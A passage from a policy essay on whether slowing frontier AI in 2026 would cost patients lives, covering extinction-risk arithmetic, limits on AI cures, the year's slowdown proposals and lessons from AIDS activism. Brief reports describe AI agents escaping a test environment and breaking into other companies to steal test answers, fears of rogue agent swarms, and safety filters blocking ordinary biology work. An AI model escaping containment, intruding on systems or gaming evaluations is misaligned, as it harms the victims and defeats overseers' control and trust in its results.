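A much simpler calculation shows how small a reduction in extinction risk could justify a delay. Suppose frontier AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, and a slowdown postpones this by one year. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, and 6 million is about 0.07 percent of that. The delay would therefore save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.93 percent.

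If AI would have prevented every death in that year, the break-even reduction would be about 0.76 points. It is much larger in Bostrom's basic model, where the death rate is 2.5 percent and a year's delay therefore leads to about 205 million deaths. This is why launching immediately is the better choice in the model at a 5 percent risk, even when a year of safety work would lower that risk by half a percentage point.

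The illustration counts the death of a 90-year-old and the death of a child equally, which probably overstates the harm of delay, since most people who die in a given year are old. It leaves out the pain, disability and poverty that AI might relieve, as well as harms from AI short of extinction. It also leaves out everyone who would be born later, and counting them would make even a tiny reduction in risk worth a long wait.

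Most importantly, it assumes that the delay makes AI safer. Several of the failures on Bostrom's list could make AI more dangerous, and then a slowdown would both delay treatments and raise the risk of extinction. Nobody can measure a change of 0.07 percentage points in the chance of extinction, but the threshold is low enough that anyone who takes the danger seriously should argue mainly about whether a particular slowdown would reduce that danger at all.

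### What limits cures

The figure of 6 million could be far too high for the next several years. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in The Atlantic (*I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*) that AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon. She has an unusual claim to speak for patients because she carries a mutation that greatly increases her risk of several cancers, and at 35 she had recently had her ovaries removed. Amodei mentored her when she was a student and he was working on cancer detection. Yet in June 2026 she hoped that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, would disappoint.

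Pierson is doubtful mainly because cancer differs from the fields where AI has advanced fastest. An AI system can play millions of chess games against itself, with a clear result each time. Cancer researchers have limited data from experiments and trials that take years, and they cannot ethically experiment on patients at will. She adds that researchers have not yet made full use of existing AI. She still expects AI to contribute to a cure, and would welcome more powerful systems if cures were their only effect.

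Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, made a broader version of this case in the Center for Humane Technology interview. Her employer organized the 2023 pause letter, so she is not neutral, but she supports specialized medical AI and wants much more funding for it. She says more than 90 percent of treatments that work in mice fail in people. A COVID vaccine trial could produce results quickly because people fall ill within days of exposure, while a trial for cancer or Alzheimer's often has to follow patients for five or six years. Using AI to generate more candidate drugs doesn't increase the number of patients available to test them.

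Javorsky's favorite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It succeeded partly because scientists had spent decades building a public database of protein structures for it to learn from. No comparable database exists for how a tumor develops in a patient over ten years. Applied Symbiotic Intelligence's *Superintelligence won't cure cancer* corrects one detail, her claim that the United States had no national collection of shared cancer data. One exists and covers 139,000 people, but the blog argues that researchers have not turned it into the kind of public contest with checkable answers that made protein folding solvable.

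Some of Javorsky's other arguments are weaker. She says that no computer could simulate a minute of a human body from the laws of physics, but AlphaFold predicts protein structures without simulating every atom, and a useful model of disease may not need that detail either. She also compares more than $540 billion of spending on advanced AI in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. That comparison leaves out what drug companies spend on cancer, and it is unclear that much of the AI money would otherwise have gone to medicine.

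Other writers agree that intelligence is not the main shortage. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* emphasizes instruments, institutions and real-world data. Marcus, in *F cancer*, says scientists do not understand biology well enough to predict which drugs will be safe in people, but a more capable AI might improve that understanding. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, says the main constraint is finding the right targets, the molecules a drug should act on. She thinks AI could speed this up if researchers combined it with a search for mechanisms that several diseases share.

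People also have different ideas of how AI would cure disease. Demsas (2026) writes in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has in mind tools such as AlphaFold that speed up drug discovery, while Amodei is relying on AI that builds better AI until it can solve almost anything. A frontier slowdown would directly delay Amodei's route but might barely affect Hassabis's. The two routes are not entirely separate, however, because general-purpose models already help scientists write code and analyze data.

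### Would better drugs mean faster trials?

In his 2024 essay, Amodei answered the objection about trials by arguing that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators move quickly when a drug works very well. More recently, he guessed that trials might take one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo calls this kind of reasoning flawed because, she says, a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest obstacle to progress.

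The history of AIDS drugs partly supports Amodei. The main AZT trial ended early because far fewer patients died on AZT than on placebo, and the FDA approved indinavir in six weeks. AIDS activists had calculated that a highly effective drug needs a much smaller trial than a modestly effective one.

But even an excellent drug can need a long trial. The AZT patients were close to death, so a difference in survival appeared within months, and HIV researchers eventually had a blood test that reliably predicted how patients would do. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds might work perfectly and still take ten years to prove. AI might help find a blood test for that too, but researchers would have to check it against what happened to real patients, because trusting a surrogate measure too early is dangerous, as aducanumab showed.

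So cures will probably arrive more slowly than Amodei predicts, although one year is a reasonable guess for some very effective drugs. Even so, if a drug takes a year to discover and eight years to test, a one-year pause in discovery still delays it by a year. The pause causes no delay only if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, so that an extra one would have to wait anyway. Javorsky thinks something like this is happening. If she is right, money for trials and patient data would save more lives in the near future than a faster frontier model.

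### Who takes the risk

AIDS activists asked to be allowed to take risks with their own bodies. A man who took ddI through the expanded access program risked pancreatitis only for himself. He could read about the side effects, talk to his doctor and stop taking the drug. His choice might make a trial harder to finish, which could hurt later patients, but it could not directly kill anyone else.

The main weakness in Bostrom's surgery comparison is that a surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed, whereas a failure with superintelligence could kill people who never wanted it. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

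Even that would be only partly like a patient's consent, since the minority would face the same danger. Governments do impose some risk on unwilling people whenever they approve a power plant or a highway. They aren't expected to get unanimous agreement, but they are supposed to keep the risk small and give the public some say. A 20 percent chance of extinction, which would be acceptable under some of Bostrom's models, is far larger than the risks people normally allow governments to impose.

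Transplants of pig organs are a closer medical parallel. A dying patient may be willing to try anything, but a pig virus could in principle adapt to humans and spread. US health authorities do not treat the patient's consent as sufficient, because the patient cannot accept that risk on other people's behalf. They call for screening the animals, monitoring the patient for life, and informing the patient's close contacts about the danger.

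Parallel track worked because ddI could go to the people who wanted it while everyone else waited for the trials. The risk from a superintelligence that might kill everyone can't be limited to volunteers. The AIDS comparison fits a sepsis alarm or an experimental drug that AI helped design much better, because the main risks fall on the patients who might benefit.

If slowing frontier AI postpones a cure from 2035 to 2037, some patients will die in between, and most of them will have had no say in the delay. Pierson is willing to wait longer for medical advances so that society has more time to prepare for AI's other effects. She can accept that risk for herself, but other people with her mutation might choose differently.

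## Who spoke for patients when AI slowdowns were proposed in 2026

Between June and September 2026, the heads of several AI companies and a number of politicians called for ways to slow frontier AI. Some supporters of a slowdown also made the biggest promises about cures, while its most powerful opponents talked mainly about competition. By early December, no major patient organization appears to have campaigned on either side. Patients and nurses did protest about AI, but mostly over systems that hospitals and insurers were already using.

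### An option to pause

On June 4 Anthropic published the first of these proposals in *When AI builds itself*. The post was about "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's systems.

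Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and said all the leading companies would have to take part and show that they had slowed. It gave few other details.

Critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. The company had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, and investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. One of his reasons was that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, would never agree to one, but Musk endorsed one three months later.

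The next proposal followed a security breach. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

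A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

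### Sanders asks for a pause now

On August 10, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to pause AI development and threatening that the Senate would act if they did not. Sanders (2026) quoted each company's earlier promise to stop if its models became too dangerous to control, and argued that the models had reached that point.

Sanders was the senior minority member of the Senate's health committee, but he did not discuss how a pause might harm patients or suggest exempting medical or scientific AI. He mentioned biology only as a danger, because researchers had just used AI to create new viruses. Someone could use the same methods to make a weapon, but viruses also have medical uses, as in the Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130. Patients had more reason to question his proposal than any other that summer, because it asked for an immediate stop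 and did not say which AI research could continue.

The sponsors of three state AI safety laws took a position between those of Sanders and the companies' employees. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework. They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken capabilities.

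### What Amodei would slow

Amodei published the most detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12, 2026. He wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models if they had more time. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

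His first step was for every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third was an agreement with China and other authoritarian countries. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list four versions of such an agreement, from the easiest to the hardest to reach:

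1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model.
3. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.
4. A substantial reduction in the overall pace of AI development, or a pause.

The first would hardly affect patients, though it might make some legitimate biology harder. Tests before release might delay a model by weeks or months. The third and fourth could matter much more. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and a speed limit would apply to the self-improving AI he relies on for this.

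Amodei hoped that slowing down would add a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. If cures were delayed by the same amount, patients would wait 10 to 40 percent longer than he originally forecast (one year added to ten, or two added to five). That is probably close to the maximum delay, since clinical trials would take much of the time anyway and scientists could keep using existing models. He also stressed that pacing did not mean stopping model training or technical progress.

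The plan would barely touch the specialized tools already in hospitals, and embedded evaluators would have no reason to inspect them.

### Nine hours of agreement, and the opposition

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recorded how quickly other AI leaders supported Amodei's essay on September 12. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right direction at 7 p.m.

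Altman, Hassabis and Musk meant different things by a slowdown. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Hassabis had proposed a standards body that industry would probably have to fund so that it could afford technical experts and large-scale tests. Drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's reviewing since 1992 on similar grounds. Musk wanted competitors to spend a week or two examining each other's models before release.

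Other executives objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Customers would presumably be in less of a hurry to buy Nvidia's chips during a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, worried that a few powerful American companies would write the rules for everyone else.

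President Trump was the most important opponent of a slowdown. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He then called the risks of AI a hoax and efforts to limit it a "SICK conspiracy", and said he was enough of a guardrail (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). His former adviser David Sacks dared the companies to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they had only wanted regulations that suited them.

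These objections were about markets, rivals and political motives. In the remarks that Huamani collected, neither Huang nor Zuckerberg argued, as Marc Andreessen had in 2023, that a slowdown would kill patients. A claim about competition is perhaps safer for an executive, because if Huang had said how many people a slowdown would kill, reporters would have asked which drug those people were waiting for.

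The companies carried out part of Amodei's first step that fall. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. But evaluators don't limit how fast a company works, and the companies kept releasing stronger models. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they left the United States competitive with China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". A coordinated slowdown had barely begun by December, so patients could not have lost much to it.

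### Who talked about cures

In his September essay, Amodei used his own family's experience to show the harm of delay. He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Delay kills people like his father, who fall ill shortly before a cure arrives. Amodei still thought the risks justified going more slowly.

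Other supporters of pacing also expected cures. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, listed curing diseases first among the benefits of AI in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic wrote in its June post that self-improving AI could do enormous good in areas such as health care. All of them treated the hope of cures as a reason to build the technology carefully. They seem to have assumed that a slowdown would only delay the cures somewhat, while a catastrophe might mean nobody got them.

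This argument is also good for business. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), a software developer's blog post from November, quoted a clip in which Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He added that the company that handled the risks properly would be the one society allowed to operate. He presumably hopes that company will be Anthropic. But his interests are mixed, because a slowdown that worked would also delay his own products.

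Those who warned that slowing AI could harm patients were mostly commentators and businesspeople. Mika Newton, who made the fullest case, runs a medical-records company. *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (Stinson, 2026), a late-September column on the conservative site Townhall, argued that slowing AI in health care could harm patients. Like Newton's argument, Stinson's applies more to medical tools than to frontier models. Joel Thayer wanted the companies to work on cancer and hoped they would turn away from the self-improving AI that also worried Amodei.

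Think tanks raised objections that did not depend on whether AI would cure anything. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the danger, citing the group's own research against the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI system. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that companies would still control the evaluators they had voluntarily let in.

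A week before Amodei's essay, Arianna Huffington wrote in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (2026) that predictions of AI curing all diseases were overblown and oversimplified, though she and Altman had backed a company in 2024 that was building an AI health coach. If she is right, patients would lose less from a slowdown than Amodei or Newton believes.

### The missing patient groups

The cancer, Alzheimer's and rare-disease groups that regularly lobby the FDA do not appear to have taken a public position on the June, July, August or September proposals. They had plenty of opportunities to do so, since Congress was discussing AI, midterm elections were approaching, and reporters were asking prominent people for their opinions. The Huntington's groups that had petitioned the FDA in January were campaigning for a treatment that already existed.

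Their silence is weak evidence of what patients think. A charity might welcome faster research and also fear a catastrophe, or see no reason to join an argument among technology companies. But it means Newton and the others were speaking about patients without any visible mandate from them. The AIDS activists had disagreed bitterly over who represented people with AIDS, but many of those arguing were ill themselves.

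Nobody had offered patients a formal role either. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that a handful of companies should not control the slowdown and asked for broad representation of countries and fields, but the only example he named was academia. ACT UP had demanded voting seats on every committee that designed a trial.

A few people spoke from experience of illness or risk. Emma Pierson was willing to wait longer for medical advances despite her inherited risk of cancer. Amodei, a cancer survivor, reached a similar conclusion, though he is a very unusual patient because he heads an AI company.

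Matthew Zachary, a brain-cancer survivor who founded a charity for young adults with cancer, made a different complaint in November. In *Come With Me If You Want To Live*, Zachary (2026) said everyone was building AI for cancer patients and asked whether anybody had checked that they wanted "yet another freaking platform". He listed products such as AI companions, symptom managers and "copilots" for cancer care, and joked about people handing their genetic profiles and medical histories to the robots that films had warned them about.

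Zachary's complaint shows why a company can't assume that patients are on its side. People with AIDS in 1988 were asking for drugs that manufacturers were slow to release, while Zachary describes companies pushing products on patients who never asked for them. He was not arguing for a slowdown, though, and a patient who finds these products useless might still be desperate for a better drug.

### Anger at AI that was already in use

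Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old former climber in Seattle, has a narrowed spinal canal that makes it painful to stand. His doctor recommended a procedure to relieve the pain, but Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, refused to cover the steroid injection that was part of it. His doctors sent more documents and tried twice more, but Medicare refused each time. Magnuson then learned that AI had been involved. "It's a bot?" he asked (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*).

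Magnuson lives in one of six states where Medicare is testing AI to reduce wasteful treatment. Private companies review doctors' requests for certain procedures and can earn a share of the money Medicare saves. This gives them a reason to refuse requests, although they are supposed to follow Medicare's existing coverage rules. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on any refusal, so a bot may not literally have rejected Magnuson. That distinction would matter little if the clinician simply approved whatever the software recommended.

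Some of the procedures in the program do little for many patients, and unnecessary spinal injections carry risks, so careful review could help people as well as save money. Magnuson's case shows how an AI system can keep a patient from a treatment, as ACT UP accused the FDA of doing in its slogans, though one case can't show how often the program makes mistakes. If patients organized over AI in 2026, this was a more obvious target than a delay to future models, because Magnuson knew what he had been refused and by whom.

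Nurses were better organized. In April 2024 members of the California Nurses Association protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco with signs telling people to trust nurses instead of AI. They feared hospitals would install poorly tested software and use it to override nurses' judgment. In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike, mainly over staffing, benefits and violence at work, but also for limits on how hospitals used AI.

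The nurses had their own jobs to protect, so they can't be treated simply as a voice for patients. They may still be right about some of the tools, such as Epic's sepsis software. The nurses' demands would slow the use of AI in hospitals, which the September proposals largely left alone, but not frontier development. In that sense, the most active campaigners in health care were asking for almost the opposite of what Newton wanted on the subject he knows best.

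### When the government held back frontier models

The US government restricted frontier models for part of 2026, though not under any of these plans. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into access tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Nolan described the administration's approach as having few rules and little transparency. In September, the same administration dismissed calls for a slowdown, which is odd because it had just imposed a short one.

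Patients and medical researchers do not seem to have been prominent in the dispute, although it gave them a chance to say what they were losing. Nolan describes it as a matter between the companies and the government. One likely reason is that the restrictions were short. A scientist who lost Fable 5 for a few weeks could presumably keep working with an older model or a competitor's. Even if the interruption slightly delayed some useful research, it would be very hard to trace any patient's death to it.

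Biologists have a more lasting problem with safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic added filters to its most capable model to block help with biological and chemical weapons, among others. That September it acknowledged that the filters sometimes blocked ordinary work, though it said it had halved the number of false alarms since May. A virologist's question about how a pathogen infects cells may look much like a question from someone planning an attack. Vaccine researchers therefore have a legitimate complaint, and they could identify the experiments that refusals had delayed. But their complaint does not appear to have entered the public argument over slowing AI. The problem is also fairly simple to fix in principle, since a company can check who a scientist is and give them wider access.

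### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People fought much harder to keep a chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users relied on GPT-4o for conversation and emotional support, and found GPT-5 cold. So many complained that Altman restored the old model for paying customers within days.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o again the following month. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. Users signed petitions, posted under the slogan "keep4o" and canceled subscriptions, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

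Some of these users said GPT-4o had helped them cope with illness, disability or grief. They were would-be beneficiaries only in a loose sense, because they already had the model and were trying to keep it. Hardly any of them claimed that removing it would delay a cure. Medical researchers had little reason to join them, since newer models were better at scientific work.

In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it flattered people excessively. Several families later sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives' suicides. As with AIDS drugs, people disagreed over whether adults should be free to use something that helped them but might harm others. Unlike people with AIDS in the 1980s, though, the users were facing a company that had decided, without a regulator's order, to stop offering a product.

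The campaign succeeded when many paying customers were angry at once and failed when most had moved on. It is better evidence that people will organize to keep an AI system they use every day than that they will organize for undiscovered treatments.

### What the public wanted

In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. But the question was about the pace of AI in general and didn't mention what people might give up if it slowed down. Someone thinking of job losses or fake videos could answer "too fast" without considering medicine.

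Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on medical care than about its effect on the country as a whole. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. Forty-four percent expected a positive effect on medical care, a higher share than for any other area Pew asked about, while only 17 percent expected a positive effect on the country. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, of whom 84 percent expected a positive effect on medical care and 56 percent on the country. The survey is more than two years old, and models have improved enormously since, so the exact numbers have probably changed.

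Given the gap between 44 and 17 percent, many people evidently expected AI to improve medicine but did not expect it to be good for the country. Ruxandra Teslo, who was skeptical about faster clinical trials, has also argued that cures will not calm people's fears about AI, and the Pew figures fit her view. A woman whose cancer was cured with AI's help might be grateful and still worry about her job, or about somebody using a similar model to design a virus.

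Reece had a related doubt about Amodei's approach. He thought the promise to end major diseases was the best justification for Anthropic he had seen, but suspected that constant warnings of disaster would make people distrust every AI company, including the careful ones.

Teslo's claim is still hard to test because Pew measured people's hopes, and no frontier model has yet produced a cure that large numbers of patients can take. People saved by such a cure might see AI's risks differently from people who had only heard predictions, and they would have a much more concrete reason to object if a government wanted to slow down the next model.

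## Whether AI's would-be beneficiaries could organize as AIDS activists did

No patient movement against an AI slowdown had appeared by December 2026, but there was no sign of ACT UP two months before it was founded either. Whether people who hope for AI cures could organize the same way depends on what made AIDS activists effective. Scholars have mainly studied who gains and loses from a policy, how much attention a disease gets, and how activists win scientists' respect.

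### Who gains, who loses and who knows it

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book on regulation, lists the four combinations, given here with Wilson's names. If a few people gain a lot and everyone else bears a small cost, the few organize and hardly anyone opposes them (client politics). If everyone gains a little and a few bear large costs, the few fight back, and the policy usually needs a champion who can rouse the public (entrepreneurial politics). If one small group gains and another bears the costs, the two fight each other (interest-group politics). If both costs and benefits fall on nearly everyone, public opinion tends to decide (majoritarian politics).

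Early access to AIDS drugs was close to client politics, since people with AIDS stood to gain and the risk of weaker evidence fell mostly on future patients. An AI slowdown looks more like entrepreneurial politics, since everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe, while AI companies and chipmakers would know exactly what they were losing. The patients AI could have helped might lose even more than those companies, but they are scattered.

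Scattered groups usually organize badly. Melnick gives the classic example of clean air, which benefits each person only slightly, while a few already organized companies pay to clean it. This doesn't quite fit patients, because each could gain enormously from a cure. Their difficulty is closer to the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection to Wilson, that often nobody knows in advance who will gain or lose. A healthy woman who will develop pancreatic cancer in 2034 has no reason to protest in 2026, whereas a man with ALS does, although he can't know whether faster AI would produce anything in time for him.

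Wilson also observed that officials mainly try to avoid catastrophes, which at the FDA meant another thalidomide. Officials running an AI slowdown would probably worry about a dangerous model in the same way, unless patients made deaths from delay just as embarrassing.

### What speeds up the FDA

Daniel Carpenter tried to measure how much pressure from patients affects the FDA. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examines the agency's reviews of 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It compares review times with the budgets of patient groups, the number of *Washington Post* stories that mentioned each disease, and other factors.

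Publicity had a large effect. Approved drugs in the sample took about 25 months to review on average, and an increase of 289 stories, one standard deviation, was associated with a review 8.7 months shorter, after controlling for how common and deadly the disease was. A disease's death rate made no measurable difference by itself, and neither did the party in control of Congress or the White House. A rich patient group seemed to help mainly when other drugs for the disease were already on sale. In a related study, Carpenter concluded that patient groups and the press influence the FDA mostly by showing it which diseases the public cares about.

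These are correlations, and reporters may write more about a disease when a promising drug is on the way. The researchers also had to drop about a third of the drugs from this part of the analysis because data on many diseases were missing. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that hiring also sped up reviews, which became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added to its staff. If both estimates are right, 289 newspaper stories shortened reviews about as much as hiring 260 employees.

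Carpenter and his colleagues also argued that demand for new drugs fades once patients have a first one, and gave AIDS after AZT as their main example. It is a strange one, since ACT UP's biggest protests came after the FDA approved AZT. But a better first drug probably would have weakened the movement. The models scientists already have might similarly weaken a patient movement against an AI slowdown, since officials could tell patients that the search for cures was continuing.

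Carpenter's findings also apply only to finished drugs waiting for a decision. People who hope for cures from a future model have no application for officials to approve more quickly.

### How activists became credible

Publicity could get activists a meeting, but they also needed to know what to ask for. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they persuaded AIDS researchers to take them seriously. They started by learning the technical language. At an early meeting, someone handed the San Francisco activist Brenda Lein a stack of papers about a foot high on a single drug. She understood none of it at first, and read it about ten times until she did. Douglas Richman, who had worked on the AZT trial, told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student who gave a talk like Mark Harrington's first one to researchers, but he thought Harrington later became an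 important contributor.

Activists also convinced researchers that they spoke for patients. This gave them leverage, because a trial needs volunteers who will join and follow the rules, and activists could influence whether patients did. But that claim was never entirely secure. One activist who later went to medical school said she had represented activists, who were only "a subset of people with AIDS".

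Their best arguments were moral and scientific at once, as with the demand to open trials to women and drug users.

Finally, they took sides in existing disputes among scientists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which enroll very similar patients to get clean results, with "pragmatic" trials that resemble ordinary medical practice. Activists backed the pragmatic kind. "You only get to be a pure subject once," said one of them, Terry Sutton. He wanted to join a trial of a drug he hoped would save his sight, but the investigators excluded anyone who had taken another drug for the same condition.

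Patients could use some of these methods in a dispute over AI. AI researchers already disagree about a slowdown, so patients would find experts on either side, and a chatbot can help a beginner understand a foot-high stack of papers. But companies can train a frontier model without patient volunteers. Patients could refuse to join a hospital's trial of an AI tool, but that would only delay what they wanted.

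Epstein also stresses that many people with HIV were young and had years of good health after a positive test, which gave them time to organize. A person with ALS may have very little time. The closest equivalents today are people who are still well enough to lobby in Washington but know from a genetic test that they will probably become ill, such as carriers of the Huntington's gene.

### AIDS in 1988 and AI in 2026

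Together, these accounts and the history of ACT UP suggest six conditions that helped the movement.

| Condition | AIDS in 1988 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people facing death soon | People with AIDS, who typically lived about a year after diagnosis | People with ALS or advanced cancer, though nobody knows whom faster AI would save |
| Named treatments that someone is withholding | Pentamidine, ganciclovir and others, many of which did not work | No known cure that a frontier slowdown would block |
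| One agency able to give way | The FDA, although NIAID caused some of the delay | Several companies, Congress, the White House and foreign governments |
| An existing community | Gay newspapers, organizations and doctors | Strong groups for many diseases, none of them organized around the pace of AI |
| Acquired expertise | Activists who had learned virology and trial design | Easier to acquire, but companies hold much of the evidence |
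| Allies | Community doctors, some officials and opponents of regulation | President Trump, some technology executives and free-market groups |

Patients who opposed a slowdown in 2026 would have had more powerful allies than ACT UP did, and communities at least as well organized, but they lacked a named treatment to demand and a single target to pressure.

It is easier to argue against a delay when you can name what is being delayed. In May 2026, newspapers reported that Trump was considering a government veto over new AI models. Ross Marchand, who runs a taxpayers' advocacy group, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) that this would repeat the FDA's mistakes. He named therapies that the FDA had held back despite patients' protests, including uniQure's for Huntington's disease and Replimune's for melanoma. But his warning about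 AI could refer only to unspecified services "capable of saving countless patients' lives".

But the veto Marchand opposed would have given patients a target. If one office decided which models companies could release, patients could petition it, sue it and lie down outside with cardboard tombstones. A voluntary agreement among five or six companies would be much harder to protest, because each company could blame the others. Formal regulation of AI might therefore make a patient movement more likely.

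### How a movement could form quickly

Patients can organize fast when they have something specific to ask for. The Huntington's groups delivered their petitions within three months after uniQure announced that the FDA had changed its mind. Patients could also copy earlier campaigns. Epstein recounts that more than 180 groups formed the National Breast Cancer Coalition in 1991, and that one breast cancer activist learned how drug regulation worked from the staff of *AIDS Treatment News*. So the absence of a movement in December 2026 is a poor guide to whether one might form after a cure became available.

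But an AI-designed drug would not be enough to rally patients against a slowdown. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, people on the highest once-daily dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost some. A frontier slowdown would not stop anyone from testing the drug further, because the molecule already exists. Patients who wanted it sooner would have to press the company or the FDA, as AIDS activists did.

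A slowdown would cause much more anger if it interrupted a treatment that needed the model for each patient. Suppose a hospital used a frontier model to design a different protein for each patient's tumor, 30 of its first 40 patients improved, and then the government suspended the model. The next patients on the list would know which treatment they had lost and that the government was responsible, and their doctors could show reporters the scans. These patients would meet nearly every condition in the table and could be on television within days. Such a suspension is politically plausible, since export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 out of use for several weeks in 2026.

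Officials could easily end that protest, though, by letting the hospital keep using the model. The patients would then not need to demand that companies build the next one. A movement that formed this way would be strong, but it might be satisfied with an exception to the slowdown.

A badly drafted law could also shut down a working diagnostic, such as the stroke detector in Newton's warning. Hospitals could compare how quickly they treated strokes before and after the shutdown. But a patient whose stroke went unnoticed for an hour usually couldn't tell whether the software would have caught it, so doctors and hospitals would probably lead a campaign to restore it. They might win quickly, because hardly anyone who supports slowing frontier AI wants to delay stroke treatment.

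### If Utah ended its AI prescriptions

Utah has an AI service that patients could lose. Software from a company called Doctronic can renew prescriptions there without a doctor approving each one. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* describes a 12-month pilot, dating from October 2025, for refills of 30 to 90 days. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 percent after that. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the software may not handle controlled substances or change anyone's treatment.

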